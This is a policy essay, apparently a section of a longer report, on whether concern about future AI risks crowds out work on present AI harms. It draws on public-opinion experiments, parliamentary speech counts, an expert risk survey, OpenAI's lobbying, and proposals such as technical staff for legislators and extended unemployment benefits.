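Critics have complained since 2023 that focusing on future AI takes attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Burnham's decision to seek an international agreement before a British AI law is open to the same complaint. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers their editorial. If the editors were right, preparing for economic disruption might also weaken the work on present harms.

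The complaint combines three claims: that people who hear about future AI worry less about present harms, that legislators, agencies and donors give those harms less time and money, and that companies talk about the future to avoid rules on what they sell today. An experiment can test whether hearing about future AI changes how much people worry about present harms. Budgets, bills and staff numbers are better evidence about institutions. Judging the companies requires comparing what they propose with what they lobby for.

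### Frightening headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about harms AI was already causing, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

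Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Not every experiment included every question. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
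| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of present harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance alone.

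The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without generally lowering their ratings of present harms, most of which rose slightly or stayed about the same. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after the adjustment. Even if real, the drop would be small, at less than 5% of the scale's range, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

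This is good evidence against the claim about public concern, at least in the short term. But the participants read a few headlines once, and a person can rate every danger highly, while a legislature with one free week before its summer break has to choose which to address. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich statement, claiming only that a debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

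Evidence about catastrophic risk is also an imperfect guide to the effects of concern about economic disruption. Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses among the immediate harms, together with bias and misinformation. Their results therefore suggest that stories about extinction don't make people care less about jobs, but can't show whether stories about jobs make people care less about biased hiring tools. Stories about jobs might draw more concern away from present harms than stories about extinction do, because losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. They might instead increase concern about biased hiring, because people who expect fewer vacancies may care more about being treated fairly when they apply for those that remain.

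*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites research by Golin and Rauh in which people who learned how much work machines could automate became more supportive of redistribution but hardly changed their plans to retrain. Talking about job losses may therefore build support for benefits. Researchers could test for a trade-off directly by showing some participants stories about disappearing jobs, then asking all participants to divide a fixed budget between bias investigators and help for the unemployed.

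### Legislative time and money

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The argument then assumes that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it would distract anyone.

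They found the argument largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than fear does. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed California bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They accepted that some trade-offs are possible. A developer worried about bias might spend its safety budget on cleaning its training data, which may do little to prevent a loss of control.

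Their evidence consists mostly of examples, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. But later events fit their conclusion fairly well. In 2025 California passed both a safety law for the most advanced models and a law on companion chatbots. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, one of their examples, covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as dangerous models. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, work on present and future problems lost federal support on the same day.

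There is less evidence on whether attention to future AI risks draws money away from work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, soon after a wave of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. One donor's grants are weak evidence, and the foundation may have started planning the second grant before the warnings, but its funding for the group did not fall after them.

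Parliamentary speeches are a broader source. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to identify those that connected AI with work. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and the proportion of these that concerned work rose from 18% to 34%. The share of all speeches that were about AI and work therefore tripled, from about 0.19% to about 0.57%, which is still a small part of debate. Talk of extinction didn't prevent that growth.

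The politicians' proposals are less encouraging for displaced workers. About 55% of the responses in these speeches involved investing in AI or helping organisations adopt it, 22% regulation or restrictions, and 21% training. Only 2.3% involved compensation, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours as compensation. Speeches aren't laws, and politicians may reasonably spend less time on compensation while unemployment is low. But the figures suggest that help for displaced workers loses attention mainly to the promotion of AI, and much less to work on discrimination or fraud.

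American states show a similar preference. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, found that 83% discussed benefits for government services and 58% discussed risks. For health care the figures were 63% and 47%.

Scholars disagree about which problems institutions neglect. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the mainly hypothetical issues that some influential international initiatives address. In an article published the same year, the legal scholar Noam Kolt saw the opposite imbalance, in which well-documented harms such as bias receive far more resources than large-scale future ones. Both can be right because they looked at different institutions. Britain's 2023 AI summit concentrated on extreme risks, while Kolt was writing mainly about American and European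 regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties for hiring tools.

The federal retreat from disparate-impact claims is the biggest recent loss of American protection against a present harm, but it arose from a dispute over race in hiring and had little to do with future AI. The draft Great American AI Act contains a clearer trade-off. It would impose federal duties concerning catastrophic risk and stop California from requiring developers to summarise their training data. A survey of public concern would not detect this trade-off. A representative could vote for the bill out of sincere concern about catastrophe and, in the same vote, make it harder for the illustrator to find out whether a developer copied her work.

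### What 272 experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the expert survey that supplied Hung and colleagues' vulnerability ratings. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

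The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if no new efforts were made. With new efforts, five risks stayed above 10%. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while the concentration of power and the category covering inequality and unemployment were each at 11%.

The apparent similarity between economic disruption and weapons is unreliable because "catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Two million people who each lost $50,000 in pay would reach the financial threshold, which would be serious but not nearly as bad as a million deaths. The experts also had no particular record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Only 66 of the experts claimed expertise in inequality and job quality.

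When all the experts could name up to three main concerns, their answers were widely spread. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice the share expected by chance. But the study measured only what experts worry about, not whether those worries take staff or money from other work or which remedies would be effective.

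### OpenAI's proposals and its lobbying

The claim about company motives is the hardest to test. When OpenAI published its proposals for a public wealth fund and a shorter working week in April 2026, it described them as "a starting point for discussion" and invited others to refine or challenge them through the democratic process. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman. He argued that such large social changes won't happen without hard political work, and he wanted the industry to use its political money and lobbying skills to get such an agenda passed.

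Leicht's point about political work is sound. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that people had made most of the same suggestions at the Senate's nine forums on AI in 2023. A way to carry them out was missing then and still is. The Senate is partly at fault, since it had heard the ideas and could have drafted the bills.

Leicht's charge about OpenAI's motive needs evidence of what the company does. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the paper improved on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. That campaign is hard to reconcile with wanting others to develop the company's ideas into law.

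Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would use talk of extinction to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to demand more rules. This is a reasonable defence of warnings about catastrophe, but not of a promise to share wealth, which is more likely to calm people. On present evidence, Leicht is probably right that broad proposals can delay specific rules, but he hasn't shown that OpenAI intended this. A better test of its intent will come in 2027, when Democrats can reintroduce their bills on benefits and taxes. If OpenAI is serious about its proposals, it could support one of those bills, or publish its own text and say who would pay.

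### When existing law becomes a reason to wait

In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for the industry to slow down and suggested that the biggest companies should be able to coordinate. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described the mood as mass panic and a terrible setting for making policy. They saw the proposed coordination as the beginnings of a cartel, and asked why Congress should panic when it "could just use existing laws".

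The warning about a cartel deserves attention because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a hasty exemption could protect the largest companies from new rivals long after the alarm had passed. Existing law also covers fraud, discrimination and defective products, regardless of what anyone believes about the risk of extinction.

But none of those laws provides income for displaced workers. The FTC's 2025 cases against DoNotPay and accessiBe brought in $1.193 million, which would support about 92 unemployed people for 26 weeks at $500 a week. Winning antitrust cases against every large AI company wouldn't reopen the town's forty vacancies either. Wimbish and Dayen were responding to a panic about extinction, so this limits their argument more than it refutes it.

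The claim that existing law is enough is a fair answer to present harms, but it could become an excuse for ignoring future economic disruption. The White House framework, for instance, would rely on existing agencies and contains no new benefits. This position appeals to legislators because it requires no new spending, while preparation would cost money now for a crisis that may never come. Kolt points out that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook unlikely events with very large consequences, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss what they can't easily measure. He was writing about dangers such as failures of critical infrastructure, but legislators can dismiss mass job displacement for the same reasons.

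### Measures that serve both tasks

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that legislators don't have to choose between present and future risks. Their best example is *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same testers can check whether it produces abuse and whether it reveals dangerous information. Liability for accidents also serves both aims, because it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to test later products more carefully. Tokson and colleagues also fear that quarrels between people focused on present risks and people focused on future ones will deprive both groups of the political support they need.

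Their argument is stronger for catastrophic risks than for job losses. They list mass displacement among AI's harms and say that existing social frameworks are poorly suited to it, but the measures they describe concern how companies build, test and release AI. A model that passes every safety test can still replace clerical workers. Saeri and colleagues similarly conclude that technical safeguards can't solve problems of market structure and income distribution, which require competition policy and labour protections.

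| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against economic disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for legislators | Check whether a bill would give victims usable evidence | Check whether new abilities could replace whole jobs |
| Incident records | Reveal repeated injuries from one product | Show some of the tasks companies have given to AI |
| Wage records with age and occupation | Help show whether an employer's new hires are getting younger | Show where hiring is falling |
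| Red teaming | Find abusive or biased output | Almost none |
| Private lawsuits | Compensate victims | None where the loss is lawful |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Tide some victims over | Replace part of lost pay |

Technical staff are probably the best investment for both tasks. Congress had its own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, until Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to bring such expertise back. The same staff engineer could tell one committee that a hiring bill requires companies to keep the wrong records, and another that a model that passes an accounting exam still can't run an audit. Without such staff, both committees would have to rely more on the companies' own experts.

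Incident records are more useful for addressing present harms than for tracking economic disruption. If 300 people report that an insurer's chatbot wrongly refused their claims, a regulator can look for a common fault. A labour department also learns from the reports that the insurer has handed claims decisions to software, and can ask what happened to the staff who used to make those decisions. But a system that replaces clerks without making mistakes generates no incident reports, so the department would still need the wage records.

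Kolt's advice on preparing for uncertain dangers also applies to unemployment benefits. He recommends that governments use varied measures that won't all fail for the same reason, keep testing them, and be able to expand them quickly. A state could combine a trigger based on unemployment with extra weeks of benefits for anyone who has searched for work for six months, so that a missing federal statistic wouldn't stop all the help. It could test both in a few counties first. Neither measure would help a rejected applicant who needs evidence of bias, so the state would have to pay for investigators separately.

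### Signs of neglect

An agency's caseload reveals a good deal about present harms. Suppose a civil-rights agency receives 1,000 complaints about hiring software and investigates 200, and the next year it receives 1,500 and investigates 150. The share it investigates has fallen from 20% to 10%, and fewer complaints can't explain the drop. Other signs of neglect are claims that expire before anyone examines them and a new national law that removes state protections without replacing them. By these standards, the EEOC is already neglecting unintentional discrimination.

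Low spending is weak evidence that a government is neglecting economic disruption, because it has little reason to pay crisis benefits when unemployment is about 4%. Better evidence is whether the state has tested its payment system with, say, three times the usual number of claims, whether its wage records include occupations, and whether any law specifies what happens if unemployment jumps. A legislature is probably neglecting the problem if it commissions a second study of AI and jobs without having acted on the first, or if its members praise a public wealth fund but never say who would pay for it.

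Neglect of one task doesn't prove that work on the other caused it. A state that cuts both its bias investigators and its labour economists probably has a budget problem, or a government that wants to do less about AI in general. It would be evidence of competition if a state moved five investigators to a forecasting unit and didn't replace them, if legislators gave up victims' rights to get safety rules for future models, or if a committee chair refused to hold a hearing on unemployment benefits because the courts were already dealing with biased hiring tools.
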